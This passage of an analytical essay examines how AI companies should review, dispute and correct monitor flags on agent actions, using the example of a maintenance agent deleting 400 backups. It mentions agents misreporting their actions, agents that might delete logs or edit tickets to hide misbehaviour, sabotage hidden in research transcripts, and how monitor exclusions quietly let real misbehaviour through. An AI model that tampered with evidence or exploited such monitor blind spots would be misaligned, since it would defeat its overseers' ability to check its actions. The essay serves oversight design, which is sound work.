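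Employment law has a similar rule about exceptions. American employers must pay overtime unless a worker falls into an exempt category, and the employer has to show that the exemption applies. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (Kavanaugh, 2025), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the employer need only show that the exemption is more likely than not to apply, according to HR Dive. If an AI company's rule bans mass deletion except in authorised jobs, the operator could similarly have to prove that a deletion was authorised.

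The wording of a rule shouldn't by itself decide who has the burden of proof. "No mass deletion unless authorised" and "no unauthorised mass deletion" forbid the same acts, but the first makes authorisation a defence for the operator to prove, while the second requires the accuser to prove that there was no authorisation. If wording settled the question, a company that writes its own rules could shift the burden to its customers by changing a few words.

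The strongest reason to put the burden on the operator is that a miss may be irreversible. If the agent is about to delete the only copy of a customer's files, the files could be gone before the company proves misbehaviour. At a threshold of 0.5%, the operator effectively carries the burden, since the agent stays paused even if the evidence favours the agent by 20 to 1. For a few actions, Anthropic doesn't accept any proof. Its monitor is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave the monitored mode or run the command personally.

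This reason is much weaker once the danger has passed. If a monitor reads the transcript after the backups are gone, stopping the agent may not prevent any harm. A permanent note that the operator broke a rule won't save any files either, but it might affect how the company treats the operator for years.

### Would erasing unverifiable flags reward misbehaviour?

The most serious objection to borrowing the credit rule is that it would benefit misbehaving agents. If the company had to erase every flag it couldn't verify, an agent would be better off leaving a poor record than a clear one. Credit law has a milder version of this problem. Judge Tymkovich quotes another appeals court's warning that deleting every disputed debt until the legal dispute ends would frustrate the Act's goal of accurate reporting. But a borrower usually can't alter the lender's files, while an agent may have written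 part of the evidence about itself.

Suppose operators dispute 1,000 flags, of which 200 are right. Evidence is missing for 10% of the wrong flags and 40% of the right ones, because some misbehaving agents damaged the records. If the company erased every flag it couldn't verify, it would remove 80 of the 800 wrong flags and 80 of the 200 right ones.

When evidence is missing, it would help to ask who controlled it. If the AI company failed to keep the transcript, the gap should count in the operator's favour, since otherwise the company could win disputes by keeping poor records. If the agent deleted the log, or the operator did so after learning of the flag, the gap is a reason for suspicion. Ordinary losses, such as old tickets deleted under a 30-day retention policy, should count against neither side.

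It would be better to require less evidence for temporary restrictions than for lasting records. The agent could stay paused on weak evidence while people look for better evidence, so it wouldn't resume a dangerous task just because a file is missing. The AI company would have to show that misbehaviour was at least more likely than not before recording a violation or imposing a penalty.

| Decision | Evidence needed | Who loses if the facts stay unclear |
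|---|---|---|
| Short pause before an irreversible action | A small suspicion, about 0.5% in the example | The operator |
| Account closure as a precaution | At least 33% in the example, and 83% if a pause would prevent most of the harm | Depends on how much doubt remains |
| Lasting record of a violation | More likely than not, and stronger evidence if a penalty follows | The AI company |

This arrangement works only if the pause is temporary. If an agent stays paused for months, its operator has in practice been penalized on evidence that was only strong enough to justify a precaution. After a set time, the company should have to either meet the higher standard of evidence for a penalty or lift the pause.

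It also leaves open what to do with unresolved flags. Erasing them would destroy information, because several weak suspicions can add up. If an operator has ten unresolved flags, each with an independent 8% chance of being right, there is a 57% chance that at least one is. But operators that run more sessions also collect more false flags. The monitor in that example wrongly flags about ten of every 1,000 innocent sessions. The company could keep unresolved flags for limited use, as long as it compares each operator's total with what an innocent operator of the same size would receive.

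### How much is the agent's explanation worth?

Reviewers will probably want to ask the maintenance agent why it deleted the backups. Its answer is useful if it points to something they can check. If the agent says it was following ticket 4127, they can look that up, but they have very little to check if it says the user would have wanted this.

The agent's explanation is weak evidence by itself. Transluce found that agents sometimes misstate what they did. An agent that misread the ticket will also cite it as confidently as one that read it correctly.

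Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code doesn't receive the agent's own messages. The company also tested a version that received them along with the results of tool calls, and it did worse on cases in which agents had overstepped. Anthropic thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less influence. The test added both kinds of text at once, so it doesn't show how much of the decline came from the agent's messages. A reviewer with time to check the agent's claims is also in a better position than a monitor that must decide at once.

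A document can lower suspicion much more than an explanation can, as some invented numbers illustrate. If 90% of innocent agents would cite a ticket, but so would 60% of misbehaving ones, hearing that explanation lowers the probability of misbehaviour only from 8% to about 5.5%, so the pause should continue. If the engineer then produces a genuine ticket ordering exactly this deletion, and such a ticket would turn up in 90% of innocent cases and 2% of the others, the probability falls from the original 8% to about 0.2%. That is below the 0.5% threshold, so the agent can resume.

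Reviewers should treat the monitor's explanation with the same caution. In Kezendirane's experiment, one monitor raised correct flags but justified them by citing events that never happened. An AI company that relied on such an explanation to prove a violation would have no better evidence than an operator who relied on the agent's word.

### Deciding the backup case

The AI company may pause the agent when the monitor first flags the deletion, because lost backups might be impossible to restore. The company should then provide the command, the rule it applied and the part of the transcript where the agent read the ticket. The engineer should confirm that the ticket is genuine and that the agent couldn't have changed it. If the ticket covers all 400 backups, the company should lift the pause and withdraw the flag.

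If the ticket has disappeared, the engineer can still authorise the deletion now, and the job can restart without anyone establishing what happened the night before. Only the record remains in dispute. The AI company can't show that the deletion was probably unauthorised, so it shouldn't record a violation. It could mark the flag as unresolved and impose no penalty.

The answer could change if the agent had permission to edit tickets. The operator should then produce the ticketing system's change history, because only the operator has it. If the history shows that the agent deleted the ticket, the missing ticket no longer helps the operator's case. If it shows that an employee closed and removed the ticket during a routine clean-up, the missing ticket means very little.

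A burden of proof is less useful if the ticket survives but contains only a request to free up space, because the dispute is then about what the instruction covered, not what happened. More evidence might show what the engineer meant, but the agent could act only on the words it had. The pause was still sensible, since asking the engineer would have taken a minute. Before recording a violation, the AI company should have to show that it had told operators in its rules that a general request doesn't authorise a mass deletion.

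## How should a disputed flag be investigated again and corrected?

A burden of proof is needed only when the evidence can't settle a dispute, which happens less often when the flag is reinvestigated well. An AI company designing a reinvestigation process has to choose who reviews the flag, what evidence they see, how long they have and what they may decide. The evidence probably matters most, because even a careful reviewer is likely to repeat the monitor's mistake if they don't see the maintenance ticket.

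### Does a second look at the same transcript help?

A second look can help if the monitor had the right evidence but misread it. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) had seven Claude models rate recordings of an agent that pays a user's debts to friends. The ratings ran from 1 to 5, with 5 the most suspicious. When the researchers added harmless email and file searches that lengthened the recordings beyond 50,000 tokens, a standard monitor built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave innocent and guilty recordings nearly the same average rating. The researchers then split the job into one step that listed the relevant facts without judging them and another that judged the list without seeing the recording. This restored a gap of more than 1.5 points for most types of violation.

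The weakest model gained little, and a neutral list of facts sometimes hid what was wrong. The first step also had separate instructions for each type of violation, which specified what to look for. A reviewer handling a dispute has a similar advantage because the operator has explained what is wrong with the flag, but no method of rereading the transcript can recover a ticket that is missing from it.

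Repeating an audit can also turn up new problems. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, asked people and AI models to examine records of research projects, some of which the researcher had deliberately distorted. GPT-6 Astra scored 32.6% for identifying the distortions in a single audit, and 42.4% when two of its audits, made with different instructions, were pooled. The pooled score is achievable only if somebody can pick out the correct findings, and it doesn't count the wrong ones. A second audit is therefore more useful for finding unknown problems than for settling a dispute over whether one particular accusation is true.

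New evidence can make a much bigger difference. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) gave four small models an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour", plus a summary of a web server's network logs. The logs covered either an attack or a quiet period, and each model judged each set 100 times, answering malicious, benign or uncertain. With only the alert and the summary, no model ever identified the attack. When the models could search the full logs, they identified it in 81% to 100% of runs and wrongly reported an attack in only 2 of 400 runs on the quiet period.

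The logs helped less in clearing the innocent case. Correct "benign" verdicts rose from 44% of runs to 57%, and GPT-5-mini returned "uncertain" every time, with or without the logs. The experiment repeated a single attack and a single quiet period, so its results are weak evidence of accuracy across different cases. The version with log searches also added planning and summarising steps, which may account for some of the improvement. But in one run the decisive evidence was 286 failed logins, recorded in a text log that the original summary didn't cover.

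The reviewer of a disputed flag should get evidence directly from the systems involved. Otherwise, the reviewer may only recheck the data behind the flag, like a lender that checks a disputed debt only against its own database.

| New evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and server logs | Which files the agent deleted, and when | Logs can be incomplete or wrong |
| Permission settings | Whether the agent's account had access to the backups | Having access doesn't mean that anyone ordered a deletion |
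| The operator's instructions | Whether anyone asked for the deletion | Somebody may have edited them afterwards |
| The state of the files | Whether the 400 backups match the ticket | This requires a file list from before the deletion |

### How accurate are human reviewers?

In the study by Shenoy and colleagues, 25 people carried out 104 audits of 22 research records, 10 honest and 12 distorted. For each audit, they had 90 minutes, the full record, two AI audits to help them, and unlimited computing power to rerun experiments. The researchers told them that each record had a 50% chance of being distorted.

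Auditors gave a probability, either above or below 50%, that the record was distorted. If answers above 50% count as accusations, they accused the researcher in 30 of 55 audits of distorted work (55%) and in 17 of 49 audits of honest work (35%). An accusation therefore multiplied the odds of distortion by only about 1.6. If reviewers this accurate checked a flag with an 8% chance of being right, confirming it would raise that chance to about 12%, and rejecting it would lower the chance to just under 6%.

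Even this may overstate how well the auditors did. When one audit of each kind was picked at random, the auditors had given the distorted record the higher probability 59% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error ran from 37% to 77%, so the result could be due to chance. The figure was 51% after 30 minutes and 56% after an hour, but that improvement could also be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 74% and 73% without being able to rerun anything, although the study is too small to show that they are better than people.

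Most disputes about flags should be easier to settle than the cases in this study, where an expert researcher was trying to hide the distortions and the auditors had to tell deliberate distortion from honest mistakes. A ticket ordering the deletion of old backups, for example, could settle the backup case in minutes. Still, the study is a strong reason to separate the questions a reviewer answers. Reviewers can reasonably decide whether the agent deleted the files and whether anyone had authorised it. They should be much slower to decide that the agent meant to cause harm, and a company shouldn't record that finding based on one person's reading of a transcript.

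Reviewers also need to be able to mark a flag as unresolved, or they will have to guess when the evidence is inconclusive. They should be able to lift a pause and withdraw a flag themselves, because a reviewer who can only make recommendations to the monitoring team gives the operator little protection.

### Automation bias and alarm fatigue

A reviewer who starts with the monitor's conclusion may adopt it. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9%, while those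 given advice with planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

Experience doesn't fully protect people from following wrong suggestions either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust, so the effect may be smaller when people already know that a monitor makes mistakes.

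Further thought may not undo the effect of a biased AI answer. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that biased answers sharply reduced the benefit doctors got from AI help, and that further analysis didn't restore it.

Reviewers of disputed flags should first read the rule, the transcript and the operator's evidence, and write down a provisional judgment before seeing the monitor's score and explanation. They will still know that a monitor flagged the session, but the company can weaken that hint by mixing in sessions already known to have broken or followed the rule. The company can also use these sessions to measure each reviewer's accuracy.

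The second reviewer should also be independent of the first. They should be a different person who works outside the team that runs the monitor, and their pay and promotion shouldn't depend on how many flags they uphold.

Too many false alarms cause a different problem, alarm fatigue, in which people stop paying attention. *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality* cites estimates that 85% to 99% of intensive-care alarms are false or clinically unimportant. In one survey that *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* covers, 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that doctors override 49% to 96% of drug-interaction warnings, depending on the health system.

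Many of those overrides are correct. One medical centre in the same review issued an average of 48 alerts per admission, of which 92% were unimportant, leaving about four that mattered. Doctors who get used to dismissing alerts may dismiss those four as well. The centre later cut the number of alerts by 75%. If it kept all four that mattered, about a third of the remaining alerts would be important.

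Security teams have similar problems. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) describes a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% were real attacks, or roughly two to 13 a day. Another 49% correctly matched a detection rule but had a legitimate business explanation. The backup flag closely resembles these alerts, because a mass deletion did take place and somebody had ordered it.

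### Reviewing 10,000 flags a day

If a company receives 10,000 flags a day and a person spends ten minutes on each, the work takes about 1,667 hours a day, or 208 people each reviewing flags for eight hours. If flags arrive every day of the week and each reviewer can manage 30 hours of careful reading a week, the company needs about 390 reviewers. At 90 minutes per flag, the time the research auditors had, the daily work would take 1,875 people each reviewing for eight hours.

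No company is likely to do this, so each has to choose which flags people read. The table gives rough staffing for several approaches, assuming each person reviews flags for eight hours a day. The assumptions are invented to allow a comparison.

| Approach | Assumption | Reviewers needed | Who may be left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 10 minutes per flag | 208 | Nobody |
| Triage by consequence | 500 serious flags, 30 minutes each | 31 | Operators with many small losses |
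| Random sampling | 60 flags, 30 minutes each | 4 | Almost everyone outside the sample |
| Group similar flags | 1,500 groups, three flags from each, 10 minutes per flag | 94 | Operators whose case differs from the rest of the group |
| Automated first review, human appeal | 400 disputes, 30 minutes each | 25 | Operators who don't dispute |

Some evidence from hospitals supports triage. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, studied 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff typically confirmed high-severity alarms in 11 seconds and low-severity ones in 132. About 128 extra alarms an hour slowed the response to a high-severity alarm by one second, while only about five slowed the response to a low-severity alarm by the same amount. Staff seem to have kept responding quickly to the important alarms by letting the others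 wait.

The bottom of a priority list may get almost no attention, though. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* studied a hospital in China where mandatory alerts intercepted 97% of the prescriptions they concerned, warnings 54% and reminders 1%. The levels covered different kinds of problems, so the gap isn't due to the labels alone. An AI company should still assume that people will barely look at flags in its lowest category, and shouldn't count unread flags there against an operator.

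Review priority should depend on the flag's consequences as well as the seriousness of the agent's alleged conduct. A minor accusation that has stopped a hospital's overnight job should be reviewed faster than a serious one that has had no effect.

Grouping flags works best when they have the same cause, for example if 300 copies of one scheduled job were flagged. Two deletion commands can be identical even though an operator authorised only one of them, so before withdrawing a whole group, a reviewer should check that the same evidence clears every case in it.

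Automated review followed by a human appeal is probably the best basic process, if the automated reviewer gets evidence that the monitor lacked. It could withdraw flags on its own, but only a person should confirm a violation. People should also check a random sample of the flags the automated reviewer withdraws, because nobody will dispute a mistake in the operator's favour. The estimate of 25 people assumes that operators dispute 4% of flags, close to the rate of appeals against Anthropic's account bans. If an easier form raised the dispute rate to 25%, the company would need 156 people.

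These approaches can be combined. Reviewing the 500 serious flags, the sample of 60 and the 400 disputes would take about 60 people, or fewer if these groups overlapped.

Companies should also publish how many flags have no decision. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on security alerts, calls the share of alerts without a decision the "uninvestigated rate". A company could bring this rate to zero by having software close every flag, so it should report human and automated decisions separately. At Anthropic, where people read very few internal flags, the two figures would be very different.

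### Repeated and bad-faith disputes

Filing disputes automatically isn't by itself evidence of bad faith. Some operators who use an agent to dispute every flag will know that their flags are right, but a large company may have thousands of similar wrong flags and no practical way to contest them by hand.

If an operator files 1,000 nearly identical disputes, a reviewer could examine 30 at random. Even if all 30 are groundless, up to one in ten of the rest could still be valid, so the company shouldn't reject all 1,000. It could put the remainder through automated review and ask the operator to choose a limited number for a person to read first. The limit should rise with the number of flags the operator receives, or large operators would have less protection than small ones.

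Each disputed flag should get one full reinvestigation. Any further reinvestigation should require new evidence or a specific claim that the reviewer ignored evidence already on file. Allowing such claims protects operators who, like some Equifax borrowers, sent conclusive evidence the first time. Someone other than the first reviewer should check these claims.

Losing a dispute shouldn't lead to a penalty, because honest people can be wrong about what their agents did. But the company could treat forging a ticket as a separate violation, with its own evidence and right of appeal.

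Detailed explanations could also help a dishonest operator learn what the monitor misses. The company can reasonably withhold the exact score and threshold while the case is open, but it should disclose the rule, the action and the passage that caused the flag, since an operator can't answer an accusation without them.

### What should a correction include?

After withdrawing a flag, the company should first reverse its effects by restarting the task or restoring the account and cancelling any penalty. It should check the agent's unfinished steps before restarting the task. It should also review any later flags that depended on the first one.

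The record should then show that the company withdrew the flag and give the reason, such as missing evidence, misread evidence, an unclear rule, a misidentified agent or a recording fault. Everyone who received the original flag should receive the correction, and software that used the flag in a risk score should recalculate the score.

Knowing why a flag was wrong also helps the company find other operators with the same problem. If 200 operators receive the same wrong flag and 4% of them dispute it, a company that corrects only the disputed flags will fix eight and leave 192 in place. The company should search for every case with the same cause and correct those too, without waiting for a complaint.

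Hospitals investigate faulty alerts in a similar way. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists what was wrong with each alert a hospital examined. One was meant to help nurses identify patients with suicidal thoughts, but it used diagnoses such as depression from the patient's general problem list instead of the diagnosis at admission. Nurses couldn't have corrected that error by reading the alert more carefully.

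The right change to a monitor likewise depends on the cause of the error. Raising the threshold would be a poor response to the backup flag, because the monitor would still lack the ticket and would miss more real misbehaviour. Giving the monitor everything the agent reads would supply the ticket, but could also expose it to instructions planted in a file. It might be safer to fetch the ticket directly from the operator's ticketing system, with a record of who wrote it and when.

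### How successful disputes can make a monitor too lenient

Operators don't report what the monitor misses, so a company that learns only from successful disputes will hear almost entirely about flags it should remove, and its monitor will become more lenient over time.

Suppose a monitor raises 100 flags for mass deletion, of which 90 are wrong and 10 are right. After several successful disputes, the company sets the monitor to ignore deletions when a maintenance ticket appears in the session. This removes 80 wrong flags and six right ones. Precision rises from 10% to 29%, and complaints fall. But the monitor now catches four bad deletions instead of ten, and the dispute figures don't show this loss.

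Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found a similar one-way pattern in SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules that search computer logs for signs of attack. When a rule produces too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, an instruction to ignore a particular harmless case. Over nine years, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years.

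Many of those exclusions may be good ones, and the figures don't show how many attacks they hid. But maintainers don't seem to have reviewed the riskiest ones first. An exclusion lasted about as long whether or not other rules covered the same type of attack. The researchers plausibly suggest that this is because people usually review a rule after it raises an alert, and an exclusion stops the alert that might have prompted a review.

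Before using a changed monitor, developers should test whether it still catches known misbehaviour. OpenAI already tests its internal monitors on recorded incidents, so it has some of the cases it would need. For the ticket rule, the test should include cases where an agent deleted more than its ticket allowed or cited a ticket about something else. If the old monitor caught 300 such cases and the new version still catches all of them, the new version probably misses less than 1% of the cases the old one would catch. Some test cases should stay hidden from the people making changes, who might otherwise tune the monitor to pass the test.

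A company can also run the old version silently alongside the new one for a month. Reviewers would then read a sample of the sessions that only the old version flags, since any new misses would be among them. Each exclusion should have an expiry date, so that somebody has to test it again even if nobody complains.

### A proposed procedure for the backup case

The procedure below is a proposal, and no AI company is known to follow it. Its time limits are judgements about what a company could manage. The procedure assumes that the monitor stops the deletion before any backups are gone.

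| Time limit | What happens |
|---|---|
| Immediately | The company pauses the agent, saves the evidence and notifies the operator |
| 15 minutes after the flag | An automated reviewer checks the full transcript and requests any missing evidence |
| 4 hours after the operator replies | A person decides whether to lift the pause |
| 24 hours after the flag | The pause ends unless a person finds strong enough evidence to extend it |
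| 5 working days after the dispute | A reviewer decides what the record should say |
| 1 working day after that decision | The company corrects the record and notifies everyone who received the flag |
| 10 working days after an appeal | A second reviewer, from outside the monitoring team, decides the appeal |
| 30 days after a withdrawal | The company searches for similar cases and reports whether it will change the monitor |

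The monitor flags the deletion at 2 a.m. The company saves the transcript, the monitor's version and instructions, and a list of the 400 files with their dates. It sends the operator a notice that includes the command, the rule and the relevant passage, and describes the flag as an unreviewed suspicion.

By 2:15 the automated reviewer has found the ticket in the transcript. It asks the operator to confirm that the ticket is genuine instead of restarting the job, because the deletion is irreversible and an attacker could have written the ticket's text. If the operator has someone on call, that person could confirm it straight away, and the job might still finish overnight.

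In this case, nobody replies until the engineer arrives at 8:30. The engineer confirms the ticket, disputes the flag and shares the ticketing system's change history. A human reviewer checks that the engineer wrote the ticket before the session began and that the agent didn't edit it, then compares the files' dates with the instruction. All 400 files are more than a year old. The reviewer lifts the pause before 12:30, and the agent can delete the files.

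If three of the files had been newer, the ticket wouldn't have covered them, and the flag would have been right about those three. The reviewer would still have allowed the agent to delete the other 397. That wouldn't show that the agent meant harm, since the agent might have misread a date.

The reviewer then has up to five working days to deal with the record. Here the evidence is already complete, so the company can withdraw the flag the same day, giving "missing evidence" as the reason. If the operator needed time to recover an old document, the company could extend the deadline once by another five days, without keeping the agent paused.

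Suppose the flag had also reached the operator's account manager and a risk-scoring system. The company would send the correction to both and check that the risk score had changed. It would then search for other deletion flags where the transcript contained a ticket that the monitor never received. If it decided to give the monitor access to tickets, it would first test the new version on deletions that went beyond what their tickets authorized.

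The 24-hour limit creates some risk, because an agent that did misbehave might resume work before a slow investigation is finished. The company could reduce that risk by letting the agent resume without permission to delete anything. But the company shouldn't be able to extend the full pause just because its reviewers are busy.

### What outside evaluators could check

Operators can check whether the company met these deadlines in their own cases, but can't find out how it handled other operators' cases. Outside evaluators working inside AI companies could find out, if their agreements allow it. Anthropic said on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments (*An update on independent evaluators*). In November, OpenAI announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to evaluate its models' alignment,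 its safeguards and its monitoring systems (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

Most of the published plans concern dangerous behaviour that a company might miss. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their own controls, and whether reasoning relevant to such attempts would be detectable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Neither plan mentions counting wrong flags.

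Checking a sample of flags wouldn't take much extra work. If two evaluators independently reviewed each of 300 randomly chosen flags, at 30 minutes per review, the reviews would take 300 hours in total. Six people could finish in about two weeks and would get a useful estimate of how often the company's flags are wrong. They could start with flags on the company's internal agents, which would avoid giving outsiders access to customers' private work.

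Evaluators could also follow 50 withdrawn flags through the company's systems to see whether every copy had changed. If they found no failures among the 50, the true failure rate would probably be below 6%. They could test the monitor's exclusions on misbehaviour that the monitoring team had never seen. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two further examples of what matters as much as the model itself: whether monitors cover all of a company's deployments and how the company responds to concerning behaviour.

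The companies still control much of what evaluators can see and publish. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

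That reason would hardly apply to a count of wrong flags, since a competitor could learn very little from it about how to build a better model. A company might have better reason to withhold the exact threshold or examples of what its monitor misses. Evaluators could leave those out and still publish the share of sampled flags that were wrong, how long the company took to withdraw them, and how many corrections failed to reach everyone who received the flag.
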